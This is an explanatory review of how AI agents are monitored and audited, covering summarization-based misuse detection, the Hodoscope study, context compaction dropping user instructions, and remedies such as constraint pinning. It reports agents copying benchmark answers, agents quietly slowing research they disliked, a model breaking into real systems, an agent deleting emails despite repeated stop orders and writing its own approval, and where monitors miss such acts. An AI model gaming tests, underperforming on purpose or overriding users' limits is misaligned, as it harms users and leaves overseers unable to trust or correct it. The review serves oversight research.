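1. A model writes an *interaction summary* of each prompt and Claude's response to it. The originals can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summaries to a few hundred. Each summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of interaction summaries together, usually all from one user, and condenses them into a *usage summary*. This breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
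3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. This rating determines which cases go to human reviewers.
4. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The best argument for this design is that some harms don't show up in a single interaction. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the page or from a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A conventional classifier, which scores each interaction separately, can't tell them apart. A model that reads hundreds of summaries together might detect that a user requests nothing but clicks.

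Classifiers also look for the harms their developers trained them to find. Sumers and colleagues instead told the model to flag any overtly harmful use, even if their list of harms didn't cover it. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly mention. People would have struggled to find these cases by browsing, because there is far too much unflagged traffic to read and reading it raises privacy concerns.

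There is less evidence on click farms. Sumers and colleagues use them to illustrate the method but don't report catching one. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### What the validation covered

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the original prompts and responses. The sample included both real use and deliberate attempts at misuse by internal testers. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate and whether it was complete, answering "Yes", "Mostly" (minor deficiencies), "Partially" (major deficiencies) or "No". Sumers and colleagues counted "Yes" and "Mostly" as passes and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough.

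The second figure measures how many summaries passed, whereas GPT-5's 81.7% completeness on conversation summaries measures how many key facts were kept. The two aren't comparable, because a summary could pass with several small omissions.

Small omissions can matter more once a model combines the summaries. Suppose 300 interaction summaries all read "The user had Claude click a button to test a website" without giving its address. A rater who checked one summary might reasonably consider the missing address minor. But the 300 addresses together could show that every click landed on an advertisement, and the model that writes the usage summary doesn't receive them.

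Usage summaries were harder to grade because they contain more abstract inferences about a user's behaviour, so the team checked them during its normal work and found them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". However, reviewers opened the underlying interactions only if they agreed that a summary pointed to a possible violation. This procedure works well for catching false alarms, but it will seldom reveal a harm that the summary omits.

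Sumers and colleagues also measured the system's precision (the share of flagged cases that were real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that it flagged), using the reviewers' judgments as the standard. If a reviewer cleared a user after reading a summary that omitted the harm, that user would count as harmless, and the measured recall would be too high. A stricter test would require reading the interactions of some randomly chosen users whose summaries looked innocent, but this would intrude on the privacy of people nobody suspects.

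The random sample in step 4 helps most with frequent behaviour. If 20% of a user's interactions are harmful, a reviewer who opens 20 at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% are harmful, the chance is only 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), so the reviewer depends on the model to cite the harmful ones.

### Losses across two layers

A fact reaches the reviewer only if it survives both summaries:

share kept overall = share kept in interaction summaries × share kept in the usage summary

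This is exact if the second share refers only to facts that survived the first step. Someone who measures the two steps separately has to assume that they are independent, meaning that a fact's survival in the interaction summary tells us nothing about its chances in the usage summary. On that assumption, losses grow as follows:

| Kept by each layer | Kept after two layers | Kept after three layers |
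|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% |

The 98% in the top row refers to whole summaries, so the row is not an estimate for Anthropic's system. A usage summary also has to cut far more than an interaction summary does to stay readable. Three hundred summaries of 300 tokens each come to 90,000 tokens, almost the length of the novels that Deng and colleagues used. Older models kept at most 38% of the specific narrative facts when summarizing those novels. If the two layers kept 98% and 38%, about 37% of such facts would reach the reviewer.

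The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because both summaries will tend to keep the same prominent facts. Suppose that half of the facts are prominent and each layer keeps 95% of them, while the other half are obscure and each layer keeps 65%. Each layer then keeps 80% on average, so 64% would survive two layers if losses were independent. The actual total is close, at 66%, but it combines 90% of the prominent facts with only 42% of the obscure ones. An instruction given once in passing, such as "ask before deleting", would probably be lost before it reached the reviewer.

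Repeated behaviour is easier for the system to detect. If a user does the same thing in ten interactions, and each summary has an independent 50% chance of recording it, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. The method is therefore better suited to detecting click farms than a single serious act, which has only one chance to be recorded. Even for repeated acts, the 99.9% figure is too high if a model makes the same omission every time, perhaps because it was never instructed to include web addresses. Losses can build up in a similar way when an agent repeatedly summarizes its own history.

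### Later uses of the method

By August 2025, Anthropic was using hierarchical summarization to look for harmful cyber activity as well as misuse of Claude's computer use capability. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) cites automated influence operations as another harm that may be visible only in aggregate.

Anthropic has since applied a related method to its own employees' use of Claude Code, a coding agent, this time to catch misconduct by the model. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes a supervisor model that checks at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor raises about 10,000 flags a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removes common types of false alarm and recursively summarizes the remaining transcripts. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week, or one for every 500 original flags.

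In Anthropic's tests on staged misconduct, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 runs with subtle attacks and nearly all the runs in three smaller sets. The company did not test the filter, and losses from the two stages compound here too. If the filter kept 90% of the true alarms (an invented figure), only 82% of the subtle attacks would reach the summaries.

A case from another Anthropic project shows how researchers can miss a decision that an agent has written down. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an article about the company's August report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while trying to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and mostly followed the work through automated scores, the datasets and summaries.

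One agent was uneasy about the task because it resembled evading safety monitoring, although it recognized the work as legitimate research. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and it wrote this plainly in the notebook. Other agents did the same, while the scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook. The decision was the most important fact for judging the agents' conduct, but the article doesn't specify whether the summaries omitted it or the researchers overlooked it.

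Automated selection can also miss entire transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent that helped search for such transcripts had missed a set that included a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

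### Looking for unusual groups of actions

All these systems rely at some point on a model to recognize misconduct, which is difficult if the misconduct is new. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known software bugs. Some agents ran the command "git log", which lists a project's recorded changes. Because of a flaw in the test's setup, the list included the official fix, and the agents copied it. When the researchers showed such a command to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after they described the trick.

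Hodoscope leaves the judgment to people and uses models to decide where they should look. It compares groups of runs, such as different models taking the same test, in five steps:

1. It splits each transcript into single actions.
2. A model describes each action in two lines, with about ten words on what the agent did and about ten on why.
3. Software uses an embedding model to place the actions on a map, with similar descriptions close together.
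4. The software calculates where one group's actions are unusually concentrated:

   difference at a point = density of this group − average density of the other groups

5. A reviewer opens actions from the highlighted areas or works through a ranked list.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on more than 63,000 actions from three coding tests. In Commit0, which requires agents to rewrite deleted code, they found a previously unreported flaw. The original code was still in the project's history, and MiniMax-M2.5 was copying it. After the test's maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Hodoscope also led them to two known problems, the copying on SWE-bench and GPT-5's cheating on ImpossibleBench, where the tasks are impossible to pass honestly. Each discovery took under ten minutes of human review.

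The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case:

| Test | Hodoscope | Without the descriptions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced reviewing effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random reading. On SWE-bench, it did no better than chance when it mapped the raw text of the actions instead of the short descriptions. Writing the descriptions didn't require a strong model, since an older, cheaper one, paired with a different embedding model, gave similar results.

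These figures measure the search for one example of a problem in a group the researchers already knew contained it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks if every group misbehaves equally often, and that an act from a single run may not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope, like a long chain of summaries, is therefore weakest on rare events. In the duplicate-records case, one agent's failure to ask before deleting would probably not stand out.

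The researchers also added six examples they had found with Hodoscope to the instructions for LLM judges. This helped weaker judges but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's AUROC for detecting cheating from 0.967 to 0.926. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. An organization that adds examples of newly discovered misconduct to a judge's instructions should therefore test the judge again.

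### What short descriptions leave out

The descriptions help because they omit most of the detail. Zhong and colleagues tell the model to leave out the names of files and libraries, which would make the map group actions by project. A command that displays lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", so two agents that do the same thing in different projects appear close together. The model must still describe a failed action as a failure, which preserves one important fact.

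The missing names can decide how a reviewer judges an action. "Deleted rows from a database table" could mean removing 412 customer records or some temporary test data. The description would also be the same whether or not the user had approved the deletion, because the model describes one action at a time and the approval is in an earlier message. Hodoscope reduces this problem by using the descriptions mainly to arrange the map and letting reviewers click on any point to see the original action. An organization that stored only the descriptions could not use them later to check whether past actions broke a new rule about customer data.

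### The risk of inferring a motive

The line about why the agent acted is riskier because it is a guess. The model sees one action and its result, infers what the agent was probably trying to achieve, and writes a phrase beginning with "For", a format that leaves no room to express doubt. In the duplicate-records case, "For catching the remaining duplicates" and "For making a failed test pass" could both describe the decision to widen the filter, but an overseer would read the first as diligence and the second as possible cheating.

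A wrong guess about motive could also hide an action from the reviewer. If the model explains "git log" as "For reviewing recent changes", an agent copying the answer will appear on the map beside agents doing ordinary debugging. Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope with and without the full descriptions, but they didn't try removing only the motive line, so it isn't clear whether that line helps.

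Anthropic's interaction summaries also include the user's intent, which distinguishes a click farm from a developer testing a page. If a click farm operator begins every prompt with "I'm testing my website" and each summary repeats this as fact, the model writing the usage summary will receive hundreds of reports of harmless testing. "The user said that they were testing a website" is only a few words longer and doesn't treat the claim as true.

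Anthropic withdrew a claim about Claude's motive after the break-ins. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July, the company reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

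For the later assessment, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from various points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, which an overseer would judge more harshly than an honest mistake, even though the logged actions are the same.

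Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring, but they caught the other incidents. A summary should therefore attribute a stated reason to the agent and keep it separate from the action and the summarizer's own inference.

### Links from claims to transcripts

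Docent, Transluce's transcript-analysis tool, attaches citations to such claims, which makes them easier to check. In one early use, it identified software packages that were missing from a security test. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* shows how Docent can analyse transcripts in two steps. One model writes one or two sentences about the agent's mistakes in each of 100 transcripts, and another model sorts these summaries into five to ten categories. A web page displays each step's instructions and results. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents asked to analyse transcripts may cherry-pick examples or build a misleading story, and that a reader can't detect this from the final output.

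Transluce warns users that a step can cite only the items it received directly. The model that sorts the mistakes receives summaries, so its claims link to summaries, and a reader has to go back another step to reach the transcripts. Citations also can't lead to a mistake that the first model left out of its summary. If that model didn't list deleting rows without asking as a mistake, an overseer would find the breach only by opening transcripts whose summaries list no mistakes.

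## Agents that summarize their own history and lose their instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting messages anyway. In a chat screenshot described by Willison (2026), Yue asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, then orders the agent to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept running commands, one with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". Yue finally ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut it down.

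Yue blamed *compaction*, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a summary when its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) fills up. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. If she is right, the summary misled the agent by keeping the task but dropping its condition.

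Her explanation is plausible, but the screenshot shows the agent's commands, not the summary it was working from. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another possible factor. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she wasn't sure she had found them all. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on despite the messages she sent after it began deleting emails. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that readers told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but none of the messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone.

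Accounts of the damage differ too. Windows Central reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the researcher Kate Crawford, quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), spoke of the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, and it attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue. Its wording is the most careful of the three, so it would be the best account for a reviewer who had only one.

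### How compaction works

A language model knows about earlier steps of a task only if someone includes them in its input. The program that runs an agent, often called a harness, therefore sends the history along with each new step: the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of every tool call. When an agent is sorting an inbox, most of that history consists of other people's emails. Compaction then works like this:

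1. The harness counts the tokens in the history as the agent works.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, the harness sends the history to a model and asks for a summary. Usually this is the same model that has been doing the work.
3. The summary replaces the history. Some harnesses also keep the most recent messages.
4. The agent continues from the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarizes that summary together with whatever has happened since.

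The last step makes omissions permanent. If the first summary of the duplicate-records run leaves out "ask before deleting", the model writing the second one can't recover it unless the user repeats the instruction or the harness stores it elsewhere.

Prompts that request a summary usually focus on continuing the task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of them. Anthropic's is a general request for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The one OpenClaw uses, from a project called Pi, has a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences. So if Yue's agent used its usual prompt, the model left out her instruction even though the prompt had a heading for it.

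Models also compress longer histories more heavily. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The input grew 48-fold, but the average summary only tripled in length, from 981 tokens to 3,015, so it fell from 48% of the original's length to 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one made little difference.

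The content of the summaries also varied by chance. Cim and colleagues repeated each compaction ten times with the same history and prompt, then measured how similar the ten summaries were, on a scale where 1 indicates identical meaning. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average fell from 0.73 with 4,000 tokens of history to 0.49 with 96,000. An instruction kept in one run may therefore be missing from the next, even if the user and the agent do the same things.

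### Rerunning the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's case. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and set compaction to start at 100,000 tokens. The user's message asked for suggestions and included the words "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no confirmation, so that instruction was the only safeguard against the agent deleting emails.

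The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction. They then continued each run five times, using a different neutral message each time, such as "Keep going", giving 100 sessions. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. In one of these, the agent's job had been to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten messages.

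The published counts also allow a comparison between sessions with and without the instruction:

| Instruction in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so these rates are rough. Still, nearly two-thirds of the sessions without the instruction contained no deletions. An organization that looked only for harm would not learn that most of its agents had lost the instruction.

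Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. In one, the agent wrote its own statement resembling an approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Users have good reason to repeat a rule, but a confirmation step in the delete tool itself would be safer.

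### Which instructions survive

The inbox test involved one instruction and one model. To see how general the problem was, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as letting only the user send emails, not opening files in a confidential folder, and giving measurements in metric units. They inserted these one at a time into 150 long histories, normally in the user's first message, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each summary still contained the instruction. GPT-5.4 agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries in a sample.

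On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. That figure covers very different results:

| Method | Tool-using agents | Research agents | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
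| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average includes two methods that don't write summaries, and both kept almost nothing. The four combinations with open models averaged 9%, and the two with GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were about twice as long.

The chat results may be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues made each chat history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so an instruction at the start could easily seem to belong to a task the user had finished long ago. A real session on one project gives the model less reason to discard an early instruction.

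Instructions were more likely to survive the later they appeared in the history. In tests of tool-using agents with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of instructions survived if they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. People tend to set ground rules at the start, where they were least likely to survive. More instructions survived when the history was shorter, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Repeating an instruction also helped, although most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions.

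Labeling an instruction as important helped less reliably. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate in that combination from 24% to 38%, but by less than one percentage point when the instruction already began "For the rest of this session".

### Whether the missing rule causes the violation

When an agent breaks a rule that its summary omitted, the cause may be the omission or some other flaw in the summary. The tests in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) can separate these two causes. In each test, the agent receives a rule, does a lot of routine work and then gets a request that would break the rule. For instance, a company forbids emails to outside addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract draft to an external lawyer. Software checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

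Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Without a rule, the models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, so the rate would not have reached 100% even if compaction had removed every rule.

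Across five of the models, agents broke the rule in 0% of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Those counts include some episodes from a separate test of deliberate tampering. When three LLM judges rechecked 81 compaction episodes, the rates were 0% and 40%.

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Chen varied only whether the summary included the rule. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when working from an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when given a summary that left it out. Violations returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so the missing rule accounts for the entire 60-point increase.

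Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. The table shows how often the agent broke one of five company rules, with 15 episodes in each cell:

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed very obedient when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer, not the agent. The first row suggests that the agent also matters, since Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. But the summarizer clearly had the larger effect, so a company that tests its agent with one summarizer and then switches to a cheaper one can't rely on the earlier result.

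This affects who should be held responsible for a violation. An agent that no longer has the rule in its context could hardly have followed it, and the people who chose the summarizer, the prompt and the threshold had more control over the outcome. Crawford uses the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies blaming the algorithm for failures, and Ahmed reports that she wants audits to follow the whole process. For a compacted run, an auditor would need the user's original messages and every summary that replaced them. If the harness keeps only the latest summary, the agent will appear never to have been given the rule.

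Commercial and open-source agent software has the same weakness. Chen tested the summarizing component of LangMem, a toolkit for giving agents memory, in 20 episodes per model. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of its episodes and GLM in 70%. In another test, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

### Local rules and general safety norms

Five of Chen's nine tasks used rules that a particular company might set, and four used safety norms that most models follow without being told. The table shows how much compaction raised the violation rate for each, across all seven models:

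| Rule | Type | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Local | 67 |
| Don't email outside addresses | Local | 62 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | Local | 43 |
| Don't send status reports by email | Local | 43 |
| Deploy only in one region | Local | 33 |
| Don't delete production data | General | 14 |
| Don't read secret keys | General | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's Social Security number | General | 0 |
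| Don't turn off audit logging | General | 0 |

The average increase was 50 points for local rules and 6 for general ones. Training already discourages a model from leaking a Social Security number, so it refuses even after the written rule is gone. But training doesn't cover a particular company's rule that emails must be only in English. "Ask before deleting" is also a local rule, because many users would be happy for an agent to remove duplicates without asking. A developer who tested an agent after compaction with only obviously dangerous requests might therefore wrongly conclude that compaction was harmless.

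The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is placed. Many harnesses exclude the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation, from compaction. In a test with three models and the five local rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it arrived in a tool's output. An operator can put company policy in the system message in advance, but a user who thinks of a rule halfway through a session can usually state it only in the conversation.

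### Normal scores and missing rules

An agent can lose its rules and still do good work, so the people running it may not notice. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave recent models long tasks in the OpenCode coding harness and varied how early it compacted their history. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting, although GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the earliest setting and two at the latest. Early compaction clearly hurt only the older GPT-5.3-Codex, mainly on one benchmark, where its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

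The tasks help explain this. An agent's code and notes stay on disk, so it can reread them if the summary leaves something out, but the rules are only in the user's first message. In ProgramBench, one of the three benchmarks, the agent receives a working program without its source code and has to rebuild it. It must not copy the original, use the internet or submit anything that isn't its own work.

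Claude Sonnet 5 checked every compaction summary for these three rules. On average, the first summary in a run had already dropped 0.92 of them. By the tenth the figure was 1.93, and by the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt specifically asked for constraints "that should persist". These losses may be underestimates, because when the judge disagreed with a human annotator, it had usually marked a missing rule as present. The models differed greatly:

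| Model | Rules missing from an average summary (of 3) | Summaries with no rules left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

It is much less clear that the missing rules led to cheating. Salle and colleagues write that the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how it started. Their counts support this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 offending runs, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps. But the two GPT models broke a rule before any compaction in only one of their 21 offending runs. In 15 of those 21 runs, the first violation came after a summary had dropped the rule that was broken.

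Even that doesn't show that the omission caused the violation, because the GPT models' summaries dropped most rules at almost every compaction. It is fairer to compare what happened after each summary, leaving out runs that had broken a rule before their first compaction. Agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a retained one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

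Chen's much stronger result is compatible with this one because each of Chen's episodes ends with a request that can only be fulfilled by breaking the rule, whereas an agent halfway through rebuilding a program may not need the internet again. A missing rule does no harm until the agent does something the rule would have prevented. For a rule like "ask before deleting", that could be many hours after the compaction, and a reviewer would have to look a long way back to connect the deletion to the missing rule.

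Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions of people coding with Claude Code. One model extracted 269 instructions still in force just before a compaction, and a judge checked whether each appeared in the summary that followed.

| Type of instruction | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature request | Add this button | 6.2% |
| Process rule | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Prohibition or limit | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |
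| All types | | 19% |

A second judge put the overall loss at 24.5%, with a similar pattern. The summaries were good at keeping instructions about what to build and much worse at keeping instructions about how the agent should behave, which an overseer needs to judge its conduct. Half of the lost instructions never became relevant again. The agents broke seven of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of 137 retained ones (19%). This difference, too, could be due to chance.

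### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Summaries kept 17% of instructions in Wang and colleagues' study and 81% in the real sessions. Part of the gap comes from differences in which instructions were counted. More than a third of those in the real sessions were feature requests, which summaries rarely lose, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded the task itself. If we count only process rules and prohibitions, summaries in the real sessions kept about 64%.

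The choice of model probably matters more. Most of the models in the first study were fairly small open ones, while the real sessions came from a commercial coding agent. On ProgramBench, where every model had the same rules and prompt, the average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9% of the rules, while the average by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83%. Some of that difference is because the GPT models compacted more often and so wrote more summaries of summaries. The prompt can have just as large an effect. When Wang and colleagues switched GPT-5.4 mini from Anthropic's prompt to OpenClaw's, the share of instructions it kept rose from 26% to 98% on research histories but fell from 28% to 7% on chats.

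Real instructions might also be easier to keep than artificial ones. A rule about metric units inserted into an unrelated history has nothing to do with the agent's work, whereas real instructions usually concern the task at hand, and the agent may repeat them as it works. Wang and colleagues tested this with 126 instructions that software developers had written in real bug reports. Qwen3 kept 22% of them, compared with 1% to 3% of the inserted ones, so realism helped. But no method kept more than 28.6%, so the models and prompts still account for most of the loss.

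Neither figure is therefore a good estimate for any particular agent. An organization could get a better estimate by putting a few of its own rules at the start of typical sessions and checking whether the summaries keep them.

### Storing rules outside the summary

The most obvious remedy, asking the summarizer more firmly, only partly helps. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting instruction from the user. On the chat histories, the share of these instructions kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

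Recording instructions separately worked much better than relying on the summarizer to keep them. In this method, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and checks whether it contains an instruction that should still apply several turns later. If so, the model adds a one-sentence version to a list, along with the user's words as evidence. After every compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions.

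The list also improved the agents' behaviour. When choosing between two responses, one of which followed the instruction, agents were correct about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, barely better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. The method is quick because it ignores tool results, which make up most of an agent's history, but this means it would miss a rule that the agent read in a policy document. It was weakest on rules about what the agent may do, keeping 88% of them compared with 97% of preferences.

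In Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, the harness copies each rule into a protected area, puts it back word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context still contains it. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, compared with 10,000 or more for the history. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

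That perfect record calls for some caution, because agents in the inbox experiment still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the rule. Chen's agents faced a single decision soon after the rule reappeared. The inbox agents went on working through hundreds of messages after only one reminder, which followed a summary that might already have described the job as deleting emails. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote. A user who complains, "Last time you sent that without showing me," implies a rule without stating it in words that are easy to copy.

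After the incident, Yue's agent told her that it had added a rule to its memory requiring explicit approval. Tom's Hardware reports that the contents of OpenClaw's memory file survive compaction. They should survive if the harness reloads the file each time. In Chen's tests, however, the memory entry was part of the history, and compaction removed it almost as often as it removed user instructions. Anyone relying on an agent's memory would need to know whether its harness reloads the memory file or keeps memory entries in the history.

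A list of standing instructions would also help an overseer, who needs to know what the user told the agent, as well as what the ledger shows it did, to decide whether it broke a rule. The list should include dates and cancellations so that both the agent and the overseer can tell when the user withdrew an instruction.

### Checking a summary before the agent uses it

Another approach is to test each summary before it replaces the history. After an ordinary compaction, the agent works from the summary, so its behaviour can't show what the summary left out. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps working from the full history while another process writes the summary, and it usually takes two to four more steps before the summary is ready. A judge then checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts and constraints those steps relied on. If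 it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent starts using it.

In one example, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary dropped this limit and described the task as removing the function everywhere, so the agent did that and broke the program. Under Slipstream, the agent's next steps would have contradicted the summary by showing that it considered the edits finished and meant to leave the second file alone. However, about 90% of failures were simpler cases in which the summary omitted information.

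In tests with two open models on coding and web-browsing tasks, Slipstream raised the success rate in every configuration, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The improvement came from the judge, since success rates stayed close to those of ordinary compaction when the researchers ran compaction in the background but accepted every summary. The judge rejected only 1% to 8.5% of summaries, and much smaller models judged almost as well.

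The method suits information that the agent needs right away. In the browsing tasks, 97% of the errors that compaction caused showed up in the agent's next step, and in the coding tasks 88% showed up within three steps. But a standing instruction can matter much later. Suppose an agent has read half of an inbox when compaction begins, and its next three steps are to read more emails. A summary that omitted "don't delete anything yet" would still support those steps, so unless the agent mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, the judge would have no reason to reject the summary.

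## Records of agent activity written for later audits

A judge can test a compaction summary against the agent's next few steps, but an organization that keeps records for later audits can't check them this way, because the rule an auditor will apply next year may not exist yet. Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether ledgers, short factual records of what an agent did, still contain enough information for such audits. A *writer* model turns each transcript into a ledger without seeing any rules. Later, a *reader* model gets one rule and the ledger, but not the transcript, and decides whether the agent broke the rule.

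### Nine hundred transcripts and eight sets of rules

The researchers took 300 transcripts from each of three benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, agents carry out ordinary assignments involving emails, files and bookings, and in half of the chosen transcripts they also completed a hidden harmful task. The SHADE-Arena transcripts have a median length of 27,800 tokens. Transcripts from the other two benchmarks, which cover customer service, are much shorter, at under 4,000 tokens. One of these benchmarks covers an airline and a shop, and the other covers a telephone company whose customers can also change settings on their own phones.

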